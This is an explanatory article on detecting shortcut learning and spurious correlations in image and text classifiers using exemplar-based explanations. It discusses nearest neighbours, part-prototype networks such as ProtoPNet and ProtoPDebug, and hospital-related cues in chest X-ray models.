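# Exemplar-based explanations as a tool for detecting spurious correlations and shortcut learning

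## Shortcuts, and what it means to explain a model by examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, X-rays or sentences, into categories. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to sort from training data, a large collection of inputs that people have already labeled correctly. Training adjusts the network until its answers match the labels, but it doesn't constrain how the network reaches those answers, so the network can learn a rule quite different from the one its builders intended.

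In the standard example, nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, so a network can label those photographs correctly by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups this and many similar failures under the name "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a cue, such as grass, that predicts the label in the training data but fails wherever that link breaks. Shortcut learning is the process by which a model comes to rely on such a cue. In another of the paper's examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

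A shortcut exploits a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and a label that comes from how people collected the data, not from the task itself. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, distinguish two origins. Suppose the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. If one photographer signs every picture and happens to photograph only waterbirds, the signature correlates with the label by accident of sampling. The water in the background is a harder case, because waterbirds do live near water. Collection still plays a part, since photographers went where the birds usually were and didn't seek out ducks in forests. Steinmann and colleagues count this correlation as spurious too, because the task is to classify the bird by its own features. If the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be the relevant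 feature and the bird's feet would be the spurious one. An algorithm therefore can't determine from the data alone whether a correlation is spurious, because that depends on what task people have specified.

A spurious correlation is a property of a dataset, and a model trained on that dataset may or may not rely on it as a shortcut. For example, a particular network may make no use of the tags in a dataset full of tagged X-rays.

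### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

Researchers usually test a classifier by measuring its accuracy on labelled data they held out from training. They split the data at random, so both parts share the same regularities (statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). This test is good at detecting memorisation, because a network that has only stored its training pictures will do badly on new ones. It does not detect shortcuts, because if the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, so do the cows in the test pictures, and a network that recognises cows by the grass will do well on both.

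Geirhos and colleagues built a toy dataset that isolates the problem. Each picture contained either a star, always in the top right or bottom left corner, or a moon, always in the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to sort the training pictures and did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers controlled for position, its accuracy fell to chance. At least three rules fit the original pictures: sort by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. A test set with the same layout cannot show which rule the network learned. Only data that differ systematically from the training data can do that, and building such data requires some idea of what to vary.

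Real benchmarks also allow shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide. Yet in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small language model trained without any premises scored 61.6% on SNLI, a widely used dataset for the task, where always giving the same answer scores 33.3%. The same kind of model reached 89.4% with both sentences. The hypothesis-only score shows that the wording of the hypotheses helps predict the labels, even in the test set. The model given both sentences probably relies on this wording to some extent too, though these results don't prove it.

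A network may rely on the grass in a picture rather than the cow because the grass is easier to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They generated data from two hidden features and multiplied each by a scale factor (its amplification) before mixing them into the input. The core feature gave the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut feature less often. With enough amplification, networks with a nonlinear hidden layer still relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more than shallow ones. Linear models showed relatively little of this bias. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network also favoured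 the larger object, even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. Backgrounds are available in this sense because they fill most of a photograph.

The two quantities may be harder to separate outside controlled settings. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation to the true label. It also found that when several shortcuts compete, detecting them by their availability can miss the ones that the network learns later in training.

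### Families of exemplar explanation

Accuracy cannot settle whether a model has learned a shortcut, so an auditor has to find out what the model relies on. The best-known tool is the heat map, which marks the pixels or words in an input that mattered for the prediction. Exemplar-based explanations instead explain a prediction with exemplars, which are training examples or parts of them. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, argue that this format suits people because they often reason from remembered cases. It also avoids using a second model to generate pictures that may be implausible. Exemplars also direct the auditor to the training data, which is a sensible place to look for a spurious correlation because the correlation is present there.

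The simplest way to explain a model by examples is the nearest-neighbour explanation. For a single prediction, it consists of the training examples closest to the test input in the model's internal representation.

A whole-image prototype is a training image that an algorithm selects because it is typical of many others, so a handful can summarise a class or dataset of thousands of pictures. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, objected that typical examples alone give a misleading picture of a complicated dataset. Their method, MMD-critic, therefore also selects criticisms, the examples that the prototypes represent badly. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applies it to CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. The criticisms for the class "plane" included many aircraft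 on white backgrounds, from which the survey infers that most planes in CIFAR appear against the sky and that the sky is important for the class. The first inference seems right, but the second needs care because MMD-critic, applied this way, summarises the data without involving any classifier. It can turn up a spurious correlation but cannot show that a model uses it. Poché and colleagues mention that one can bring in a model by running it on the selected prototypes and criticisms and looking for mistakes, or by selecting the prototypes in its internal representation.

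A part-prototype model uses its exemplars to make predictions. Each part-prototype is a learned vector that stands for an image patch, and the model classifies an input by how strongly it matches these patches. The matches for one image explain one prediction, and the full list of prototypes describes the whole model. Few people have checked whether these explanations are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model actually computes, although they seem well suited to auditing a model. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, analysed 101 core papers on prototype methods in medical imaging. Only 26 offered explicit explanations by parts or by whole cases, and only four tested whether those explanations were faithful.

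Top-activating images are the training images on which one internal component of a model responds most strongly. They describe that component, and hence the model in general, rather than any particular prediction. A person must work out what the images have in common. Methods that present "concepts" as small sets of image patches require the same kind of guess. In one illustration that Poché and colleagues reproduce, three sets of patches suggest a chainsaw, the saw's motor and a pair of jeans. An auditor would want to check whether the model uses the jeans as a shortcut for recognizing chainsaws.

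An influence ranking orders the training examples by their estimated effect on the model's output or loss (its measure of error) for one test input. An example's effect is how the prediction would have changed if that example had been missing from the training set. Measuring this directly means retraining the model once for every example, leaving that example out each time, which takes far too much computation for large models. Influence functions instead estimate the effect from the trained model. The resulting ranking can look very different from a list of neighbours because examples that the model fits poorly get extra weight, so outliers and wrongly labelled pictures can dominate the ranking. It usually explains one prediction, but an auditor can also ask which examples shaped the model most overall.

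### The nearest-neighbour explanation in full

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns it into a list of numbers. The list that comes out of the last layer before the answer is the natural one to use, because the network computes its answer from that list and nothing else. Call it the embedding of the input *x* and write it *h*(*x*). To explain a prediction:

1. Run every training image through the network once and store its embedding.
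2. Run the test image through the network to get *h*(*x*).
3. Compute the distance to each training image, usually the straight-line distance *d*(*x*, *xᵢ*) = ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*xᵢ*)‖.
4. Display the *k* training images with the smallest distances, along with their labels.

The choice of space matters because distances between raw pixels would pick out pictures that resemble each other, whatever the network had learned. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tested for this problem by ranking the training examples by closeness to a test input, first with a trained network and then with one whose parameters were still random. A method that gives much the same ranking both times doesn't reflect what the network learned. Every distance on raw inputs failed, as did the measures that pooled all the hidden layers. Straight-line distance and cosine similarity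 (based on the angle between two embeddings) passed when computed on the last layer.

Hanawa and colleagues also counted how often the top-ranked training example belonged to the class that the model had predicted. The average was 88% for straight-line distance on the last layer and 37% for influence functions. A measure that compares the directions in which two examples would push the model's parameters during training scored highest, at above 99%. A low score means awkward explanations ("this is a cat because of that dog"), but the test measures how convincing the examples are to a user, and an auditor might well prefer examples that are less convincing.

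Neighbours' labels can also be used to make predictions. In *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020) gave each of the *k* neighbours of a sentence pair a weight that shrinks exponentially with its squared distance, then added up the weights for each label. When the model was unsure, they used the label with the highest total instead of the model's own answer. To check that the neighbours mattered to the model, they deleted the 10% of training examples that came up most often as neighbours and retrained it. Performance dropped by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after deleting the same number of examples at random.

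### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers. The first is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The second is 3 if the image carries a hospital tag and 0 if not. The factor of 3 represents the amplification in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. The tag is easy to extract, so it changes the embedding more than the disease does. In the training data, every diseased image has a tag and no healthy image has one, so all the diseased images are at (1, 3) and all the healthy ones are at (0, 0).

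Four kinds of test image are possible, and the network gives each the label of its nearest neighbours.

| Test image | Embedding | Distance to diseased, tagged images | Distance to healthy, untagged images | Prediction | Tag on the neighbours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, tagged | (1, 3) | 0 | 3.16 | diseased (right) | yes |
| Healthy, untagged | (0, 0) | 3.16 | 0 | healthy (right) | no |
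| Healthy, tagged | (0, 3) | 1 | 3 | diseased (wrong) | yes |
| Diseased, untagged | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | healthy (wrong) | no |

Test data from the same source contain only the first two rows, and accuracy on them is 100%.

An auditor can find the shortcut easily from a healthy image with a tag. Its neighbours are all diseased and tagged, and a person who compares them with the test image will find that the tag is the only thing they share with it. A diseased image without a tag is harder to audit, and the error is more dangerous in a clinic because the model has missed a sick patient. The missing tag is the whole reason for the mistake, but the neighbours are ordinary healthy X-rays, and nothing in them draws attention to its absence.

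A linear classifier makes the same two mistakes as the nearest-neighbour classifier if its boundary lies midway between the two groups of training images, perpendicular to the line joining them. The factor of 3 can also be replaced by any *w* greater than 1. The healthy tagged image then lies at distance 1 from the diseased group and distance *w* from the healthy group, so the tag still determines the prediction.

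The auditor can partly remedy the bad case by asking for the nearest training image that the model puts in a different class, instead of the nearest images overall. Poché and colleagues call this image a natural counterfactual. For the untagged diseased image at (1, 0), it is a diseased image at (1, 3), which differs only in having the tag. This works perfectly in two dimensions, but Poché and colleagues report that good natural counterfactuals are hard to find in real datasets, because the training images are sparse and the nearest image from another class tends to differ from the test image in many ways.

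### Three steps from an exemplar to a finding

A set of exemplars can establish that a model has learned a shortcut only if the cue appears among them, a person notices it, and an intervention test shows that the model uses it. In an intervention test, the auditor adds, removes or changes the cue in the input and measures whether the prediction changes. An audit by examples can fail at any of these steps, and the toy example contains one such failure.

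The untagged diseased image fails at the start because no tag appears. Failures to notice are harder to measure. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. A person may think the objects are similar because of their colour, while the model responds to their shape. Any set of training images shares many properties, and nothing indicates which of them brought the images together.

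An intervention is needed because a row of tagged X-rays, though it looks like proof, can come from a model that relies on the tag or from one that doesn't. If we change the factor in the worked example from 3 to one half, the disease outweighs the tag and the model classifies all four kinds of image correctly. Yet the neighbours of a diseased, tagged image are still diseased, tagged images.

*Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a measure that does separate the two, called the spurious score. It is calculated from the inputs that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the class associated with it. The score is the share of these inputs that the model moves into that class when the cue is added. In the worked example, with the factor at 3, the model labels both kinds of untagged image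 "healthy" and changes both to "diseased" once they get a tag, so the score is 1. With the factor at one half, the score is 0.

A well-known photograph illustrates the three steps on a real model. An image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had labelled a picture of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and earlier researchers had interpreted this as a bias about skin colour. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) used the last hidden layer to retrieve the ten nearest training images within the predicted class. The images showed seven black and three white basketball players. Their all being basketball players was uninformative because the search was confined to that class. But the researchers noticed that the ball was often high in the air and similar in colour to the football in the test picture. When they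 cropped the football out, the prediction changed to "racket", and the new neighbours were white tennis players on green lawns, dressed in white, with one hand raised.

The prediction changed after cropping, which shows that the strip of the picture containing the ball mattered to this prediction. This does not rule out the original criticism of the model, and Papernot and McDaniel offer the ball only as a possibly complementary explanation. Cropping also altered the framing, so the test does not isolate the effect of the ball. One photograph also cannot show how often the model makes this kind of mistake.

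Rajani and colleagues report a comparable case in text. A language model trained on a small portion of SNLI was given a sentence saying that a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt had jumped into the air. It wrongly labelled the statement that his feet were not touching the ground as a contradiction. The four nearest training examples all mentioned colours and were all labelled "contradiction", so the researchers suspected that the model had learned to associate colour words with that label. They then drew a heat map with LIME, which perturbs the input and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses, and the heat map marked the colour words as important. After training on data augmented with examples that people had minimally edited to flip the label, the model answered correctly and the colour words were no longer important. This is close to an intervention test, though again for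 a single displayed example.

### Discovery and confirmation

In both cases the auditors began with a mistake and no settled idea of its cause. Their task was discovery, which means finding a shortcut that nobody had named. Confirmation means checking whether a model uses a shortcut that somebody already suspects. The same exemplars can serve both tasks, but the tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and a method that does well at confirmation may be of little use for discovery.

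Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the difference with an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. If she suspected the tag, she could test for it fairly easily. She could rank the training examples for a test image that carries a tag, since Adebayo and colleagues advise starting such rankings from an input that contains the suspected cue. She could also skip the exemplars, paste tags onto untagged images and count how many predictions change.

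Without the suspicion, she has only the test images she was given. In the worked example, test data from the same source contain only tagged diseased images and untagged healthy ones, and the model classifies all of them correctly. She will see tags in the neighbours of every diseased image, but those neighbours also have the disease, and nothing singles out the tag as the problem. A healthy image with a tag would reveal the shortcut, but somebody would have to get one from another hospital or make one, and people rarely do that without a reason. She can't run an intervention test at this stage either, because she doesn't know which cue to change.

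Attempts to discover shortcuts are also hard to score, because nobody has a full list of the shortcuts an auditor should find in a dataset as collected. Researchers often address this with a planted shortcut, a cue they deliberately add to the training data so that they know in advance what the auditor should find. Testing with a natural shortcut, one that was already in the dataset, is more realistic, but the result is less certain.

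## Coloured squares on bird photographs: how part-prototypes expose a planted shortcut

A part-prototype network should be among the easiest models to audit for a planted shortcut. Its exemplars take part in the prediction, so an auditor doesn't have to wonder whether a separate explanation method picked the right ones. In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022) added coloured squares to bird photographs and examined what such a network learned from them.

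### How ProtoPNet classifies a photograph

Their network was a ProtoPNet, a design that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. Chen and colleagues built it to tell apart the 200 species in CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of bird photographs, and to justify its answers roughly as a birdwatcher would, by pointing out that this head looks like that head. It processes a photograph in four steps:

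1. **Backbone.** A convolutional network, already trained on ImageNet, turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each of the 49 cells holds a patch vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes one region of the photograph.
2. **Similarity.** The network stores a fixed number of prototypes for each class (ten in Chen and colleagues' experiments), and each prototype is a vector of the same length. For every prototype and every cell, the network computes the squared distance *d*² between the two vectors and converts it into a score, *s* = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
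3. **Max-pooling.** For each prototype, the network keeps the highest of the 49 scores and discards the rest.
4. **Linear layer.** The network multiplies each remaining score by a weight, adds up the results for each class and converts the totals into probabilities.

The logarithm makes the score rise steeply for close matches and approach zero for distant vectors. If we ignore ε, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of 0.7 and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against the head of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Max-pooling makes a match count the same wherever it lies in the picture.

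Training has three stages. In the first, the backbone and the prototypes change together while the weights of the last layer stay fixed, at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. This stage minimises

cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the terms. Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The clustering loss, Clst, takes the smallest squared distance between any patch vector of a training image and any prototype of that image's class, then averages this over the training set. Minimising it gives every image at least one patch that is close to a prototype of its class. The separation loss, Sep, is the same average computed with the prototypes of all the other classes and a minus sign in front, so minimising it pushes patches away from prototypes of the wrong class.

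Neither of these losses depends on whether a patch shows part of a bird. If a blue square appears in every photograph of one species and in no others, a prototype of the square satisfies both losses about as well as any prototype could. A prototype of the bird's head satisfies them less well, because the head looks different as pose and lighting change and may resemble the head of a related species.

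The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training image of its class. The third stage adjusts only the last layer, with a penalty that pushes negative weights towards zero, so the finished network relies mostly on evidence for a class rather than evidence against the others. On cropped photographs, Chen and colleagues' networks were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same backbones without prototypes.

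### What projection makes visible

Before projection, a prototype is a learned vector that need not correspond to any picture. Projection replaces it with the vector that the network computes for one patch of a training photograph, so an auditor can look at that photograph. To mark the patch, Chen and colleagues enlarge the 7 × 7 grid of scores to the size of the photograph and draw the smallest rectangle that encloses the highest-scoring 5% of pixels. They also prove, under some assumptions about the weights and distances, that projection leaves a confident correct prediction unchanged as long as the prototypes don't move far. In that case, the pictures describe nearly the same classifier that the first stage produced.

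If the network relies on a blue square, some prototype must have a vector close to those of the squares. Projection should then attach that prototype to a training photograph containing a square, and the rectangle should fall on the square. Unlike a nearest-neighbour search, this doesn't depend on the auditor choosing the right test image, because the prototypes are the same for every image.

Chen and colleagues found prototypes that matched the background. The training patches nearest to such a prototype usually came from several species, and they automatically prune prototypes with this pattern. This makes sense for foliage that appears behind many kinds of birds, but it would keep a prototype of a planted square, because the patches nearest to it all come from one species. A background prototype that survives pruning is therefore more suspicious than one that is removed.

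### Squares on three species

Bontempelli and colleagues used the first five species in the collection: three albatrosses, the groove-billed ani and the crested auklet. They added a square of fixed size, at a random position, to the training photographs of the black-footed albatross, the Laysan albatross and the crested auklet, with a different colour for each species. The test photographs had no squares. They trained one ProtoPNet on the altered training set and, for comparison, another on clean photographs. Each species had two prototypes.

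Both networks classified their training photographs almost perfectly, but the network trained with squares did clearly worse than the clean one on the test photographs. Bontempelli and colleagues plot the drop without giving the scores, and call the effect of the squares "rather disruptive". The comparison amounts to an intervention test on a whole test set, because removing the squares while keeping the birds lowers the performance of only the network trained with squares.

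In one published example, both prototypes of a marked species respond to the same square, which can happen because no term in the loss encourages the prototypes of a class to differ. Suppose the best-matching patch is at a squared distance of 0.01 from both prototypes when the square is present and 1 when it is absent. Removing the square then lowers the species' score from about 9.2 to about 1.4, even though the bird hasn't changed.

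This is good evidence that a planted cue can appear among the prototypes, but weaker evidence that someone would discover it, because the researchers knew about the squares and did not test whether people unaware of them would find them. They also switched projection off in all their experiments. They had noticed that projection tends to move prototypes closer to a shortcut and so encourages the network to rely on it, which would have made the uncorrected ProtoPNet look unfairly bad. Without projection, they inspected each prototype's top-activating images. The difference hardly matters for a bright square, but the experiment does not test the guarantee that projection is supposed to provide.

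### Pixel masks and forbidden patches

Deleting every prototype that matches a square fails when both prototypes of a species match it, because the model then has nothing left to recognise the species by. Bontempelli and colleagues tried adding a loss term that pushes the two prototypes apart. One still matched the square, and the other matched nothing useful, presumably because the square was already enough to label the training photographs. Retraining the prototypes that remain after deletion is also unreliable, since any of them can start matching the square again.

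Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) had found a similar problem in mammograms. A plain ProtoPNet they trained to classify the margins of breast masses reached high validation accuracy while using medically irrelevant regions of the image. For *IAIA-BL*, their corrected system, a radiologist outlined the relevant part of the margin on 30 images. On these images, training adds a penalty whenever a prototype of the correct class responds outside the outline, or a prototype of another class responds anywhere. Barnett and colleagues found that the system classified margins no less accurately than an ordinary network trained on the same data.

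A mask of this kind marks the relevant pixels of one image. On the bird photographs it would outline the bird, but it carries no information about what is wrong with the rest of the picture, and in the next photograph both the bird and the square are somewhere else. Bontempelli and colleagues wanted feedback that would carry over from one photograph to the next. Their method, ProtoPDebug, works in rounds:

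1. For each prototype, the program retrieves the training images on which it responds most strongly (five in the bird experiments) and highlights the region of the response.
2. A person judges each region. If it shows a shortcut, the program cuts out the box that contains 95% of the response, computes its vector and adds it to a set of forbidden patches, either for that class or for all classes. The person can also mark a region as worth keeping.
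3. The program fine-tunes the network with two extra losses, one for forgetting and one for remembering.
4. The next round begins with the new prototypes. The process ends when the person finds no more shortcuts.

In the code that Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues released, the person's only task is to press one of three keys for each patch: forbid, remember or next.

The forgetting loss uses the same logarithmic similarity as the network itself. Write act(*p*, *f*) for the similarity between a prototype *p* and a forbidden patch *f*. For *v* classes,

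forgetting loss = (1/*v*) · Σ over classes *y* of max act(*p*, *f*)

where the maximum runs over all the prototypes of class *y* and all the patches forbidden for it. The penalty for each class therefore falls on the prototype that most resembles a forbidden patch. Bontempelli and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁸, so a prototype identical to a forbidden patch has a similarity of about 18.4, and they multiplied the whole loss by 100. The remembering loss does the reverse for patches worth keeping. It takes the minimum similarity for each class, with a minus sign in front, so training raises the weakest match. The researchers didn't need it for the birds, though they did use it when they applied the method to chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients.

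In the test with planted squares, every method received all its supervision at the start rather than in rounds. ProtoPDebug got one cut-out for each of the three colours of square and matched the network trained on clean photographs. IAIA-BL with masks on three images did no better than the uncorrected network. It improved with masks on more of the training images (5%, 20% and 100%), but even with a mask on every image it did worse than the network trained on clean photographs.

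The planted squares may make ProtoPDebug look somewhat better than it is. A flat coloured square looks much the same in every photograph, so a single cut-out can represent them all, and few natural backgrounds are so uniform. Bontempelli and colleagues also tried only four strengths for the IAIA-BL penalty, between 0.001 and 100, and got inconsistent results with values other than the one they chose. But they chose that value by its score on the test photographs, which should have favoured IAIA-BL. The corrected network also occasionally relied on another shortcut, the water behind a bird, which nobody had planted or forbidden.

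### Branches, sky and a chain

To study natural shortcuts, Bontempelli and colleagues looked for the species whose backgrounds misled the network most. They pasted each test bird onto the background of another species. They trained one ProtoPNet on birds alone and another on whole photographs, and compared their F1 scores on the altered pictures. F1 combines the share of images assigned to a species that belong there with the share of that species' images that the network finds, and a perfect score is 1. They kept the 20 species with the largest gap, repeated the comparison among those 20 and chose the worst five for correction, so the results describe unusually bad cases, not the average species.

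*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* exists in two versions, which report different runs. In the first, Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) found prototypes that matched branches for the yellow-bellied flycatcher and the cliff swallow, and one that matched the sky for the green violetear. They forbade these patches and trained the network again. The cliff swallow's prototypes no longer matched branches, but one of them now matched a chain that had been in the photographs all along. In the final version, the new shortcut in the second round was the sea behind the black-footed albatross.

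This kind of replacement happens because the forgetting loss penalises only closeness to the patches on the list, while the other losses still reward any patch that picks out the species. With only two prototypes per species, a strong cue can also occupy both, so that a weaker one doesn't appear. An auditor who reads the prototypes once may learn which shortcuts the network uses now, but not which ones it would adopt after a repair, so each correction calls for a new audit.

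For the final version, laypeople inspected the highlighted patches. In each round, ten new participants decided whether each patch covered part of the bird or only background. They took about six seconds per image and agreed with one another 96% of the time. In the first round, at least 80% of them judged 19 of the 97 patches to be background. This fell to 6 of 74 in the second round and 3 of 78 in the third. The process stopped with those three patches left because it accepts a prototype once its single most activated image shows no shortcut.

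The participants did not have to guess which cue mattered or know what a shortcut was. Their question was easy because the task is to recognise a bird, so anything off the bird is suspect. With the same question, they would miss a misleading cue on the bird itself, such as a leg band. They also had few prototypes to check, two for each of five species, whereas a bird network in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) had 1,509 prototypes, 27 of which were clearly matched to planted patches.

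The table gives the results by species. Attribution precision, which Bontempelli and colleagues adapted from Barnett and colleagues, measures how much of a prototype's response lies on the bird. It uses the 5% of pixels with the strongest response and weights each by its strength. Each species has two values, one per prototype.

| Species | F1, uncorrected | F1, corrected (first version) | F1, corrected (final version) | Attribution precision, uncorrected | Attribution precision, corrected (final version) |
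|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.73, 0.48 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.27, 0.93 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Mean, recomputed | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

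Some of the printed averages do not match the rows. The mean F1 scores are correct in both versions, but the first version gives the gain from 0.56 to 0.62 as 0.08 instead of 0.06. For attribution precision, the final version reports a rise from 0.68 to 0.90 as a 22% improvement. However, 0.68 is the average over only the first prototype of each species. The average over all ten prototypes is 0.72, so the gain is 18 percentage points. The first version has the same error, giving the starting value as 0.68 instead of 0.72 for a rise to 0.88. These errors do not change the direction of the results.

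The two measures don't move together. In the final version, the seaside sparrow's prototypes moved almost entirely onto the bird, but its F1 score rose by only 0.01. In the first version, the flycatcher's attribution precision rose from 0.73 and 0.48 to 0.92 and 0.91, but its F1 score rose by only 0.02. A prototype can be on the bird and still match something that many other small birds share. The flycatcher's corrected F1 score also differs by 0.24 between the two versions, nearly as much as the biggest gain in the table. The tables give no error bars, so the figures for single species are weak evidence.

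### Must a shortcut show up as a prototype?

ProtoPDebug rests on the claim that confounds (Bontempelli and colleagues' word for shortcut cues) "only influence the output if they are recognized by the part-prototypes". This is arithmetically correct. The last layer receives only the prototype scores, so a change to the picture that changes none of those scores cannot change the prediction.

The auditor may still not see the cue. Projection, if someone runs it, makes the prototype identical to the vector of a real patch, but the auditor looks at a rectangle of pixels. To interpret the vector from the rectangle, we have to assume that the vector depends on what is inside the rectangle and that a person can tell which property of the contents matters. The first assumption is doubtful for a deep network. Each layer of the backbone mixes in information from neighbouring pixels, so a patch vector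 can depend on parts of the photograph well outside the rectangle. A prototype drawn on a wing might get some of its score from a square beside the wing.

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, examined the claim with ProtoPNets trained on data containing artefacts, including a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. If the network had learned the watermark, they reasoned, at least one of the ten horse prototypes should reflect it, and removing that prototype should stop the network from relying on the watermark. One prototype did highlight the lower left corner of a photograph, but that corner contained both the watermark and green grass, and the enlarged grid of scores was too coarse to separate them. Gautam and colleagues then traced the prototype's score back through the layers to individual pixels, a method called prototypical relevance propagation.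 Most of the relevance in the corner fell on the watermark's text.

The watermark was among the prototypes, but recognising it took a second tool. With the same tool, Gautam and colleagues found traces of the artefacts in most of the prototypes, including ones that an auditor might have considered harmless, so they concluded that pruning was not a workable repair. This fits what Bontempelli and colleagues saw when both prototypes of a species learned the same square. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) use relevance propagation to draw the prototypes of all the networks they compare.

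Coarse rectangles can also cause false alarms. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) compared the standard rectangles with more faithful maps on the same collection of bird photographs. With the rectangles, the network often appeared to rely on the background, but much of this apparent bias disappeared with the more faithful maps. ProtoPDebug is open to this error because its participants judged regions taken from enlarged grids of scores, and the researchers computed attribution precision from the same grids. Some of the 19 background patches in the first round may have belonged to prototypes that responded mainly to the bird.

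The second assumption, that a person can tell what in the patch matters, fails when the patch contains several things at once. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) list this as an open problem in *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on part-prototype models. They warn that rectangular patches encourage confirmation bias, and that removing bad prototypes by hand works only if each prototype represents a single concept. A planted square is easy to identify because it is compact, uniform and obviously out of place on an albatross, but a patch of branches may also contain sky, a blurred background and the edge of a wing.

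The swapped backgrounds show that background mattered for the five species, but not that the network used the particular branch or chain in the rectangle. An auditor could check this by painting over the branch or chain and recomputing the prototype's score. If the score stays high, the prototype was responding to something else.

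## COVID-19 in chest X-rays: a shortcut found by other means and then seen in prototypes

Bontempelli and colleagues also applied their debugging method to chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, where nobody had planted a cue. Other researchers had already identified, without using exemplars, several natural shortcuts that networks trained on these X-rays relied on. We can therefore compare what the prototypes showed with independent evidence about the same data.

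### Pneumonia at three hospitals

The problem had appeared earlier in pneumonia detection. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). The researchers trained a network on combined images from Mount Sinai and NIH and tested it on new images from all three sources.

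They measured the network's performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test images | AUC of the same network |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
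| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the combined test than at either hospital alone, although the images were the same. Within one hospital, it has to tell patients with pneumonia from patients without it. In the combined test, most of the pairs to be ranked consist of a pneumonia image from Mount Sinai and an image without pneumonia from NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly.

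Zech and colleagues also scored a rule that ignored the images and ranked each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate. Its AUC was 0.861, so high because about 91% of the pneumonia images in the whole collection came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the others did. Given one pneumonia image and one other image, the rule therefore ranks 73% of pairs correctly and ties on another 25%. Counting each tie as half a correct ranking gives 0.86.

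The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana reflects the loss of the advantage the network had gained from using the hospital as a cue. The network seems to have detected pneumonia about as well in Indiana as at Mount Sinai, though the Indiana figure is imprecise because it rests on only 39 cases.

Zech and colleagues showed that a network can learn to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. Theirs misidentified only 12 of 22,062 test images from NIH and 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. They used heat maps to illustrate the contribution of features such as laterality markers, which label the left or right side of the body.

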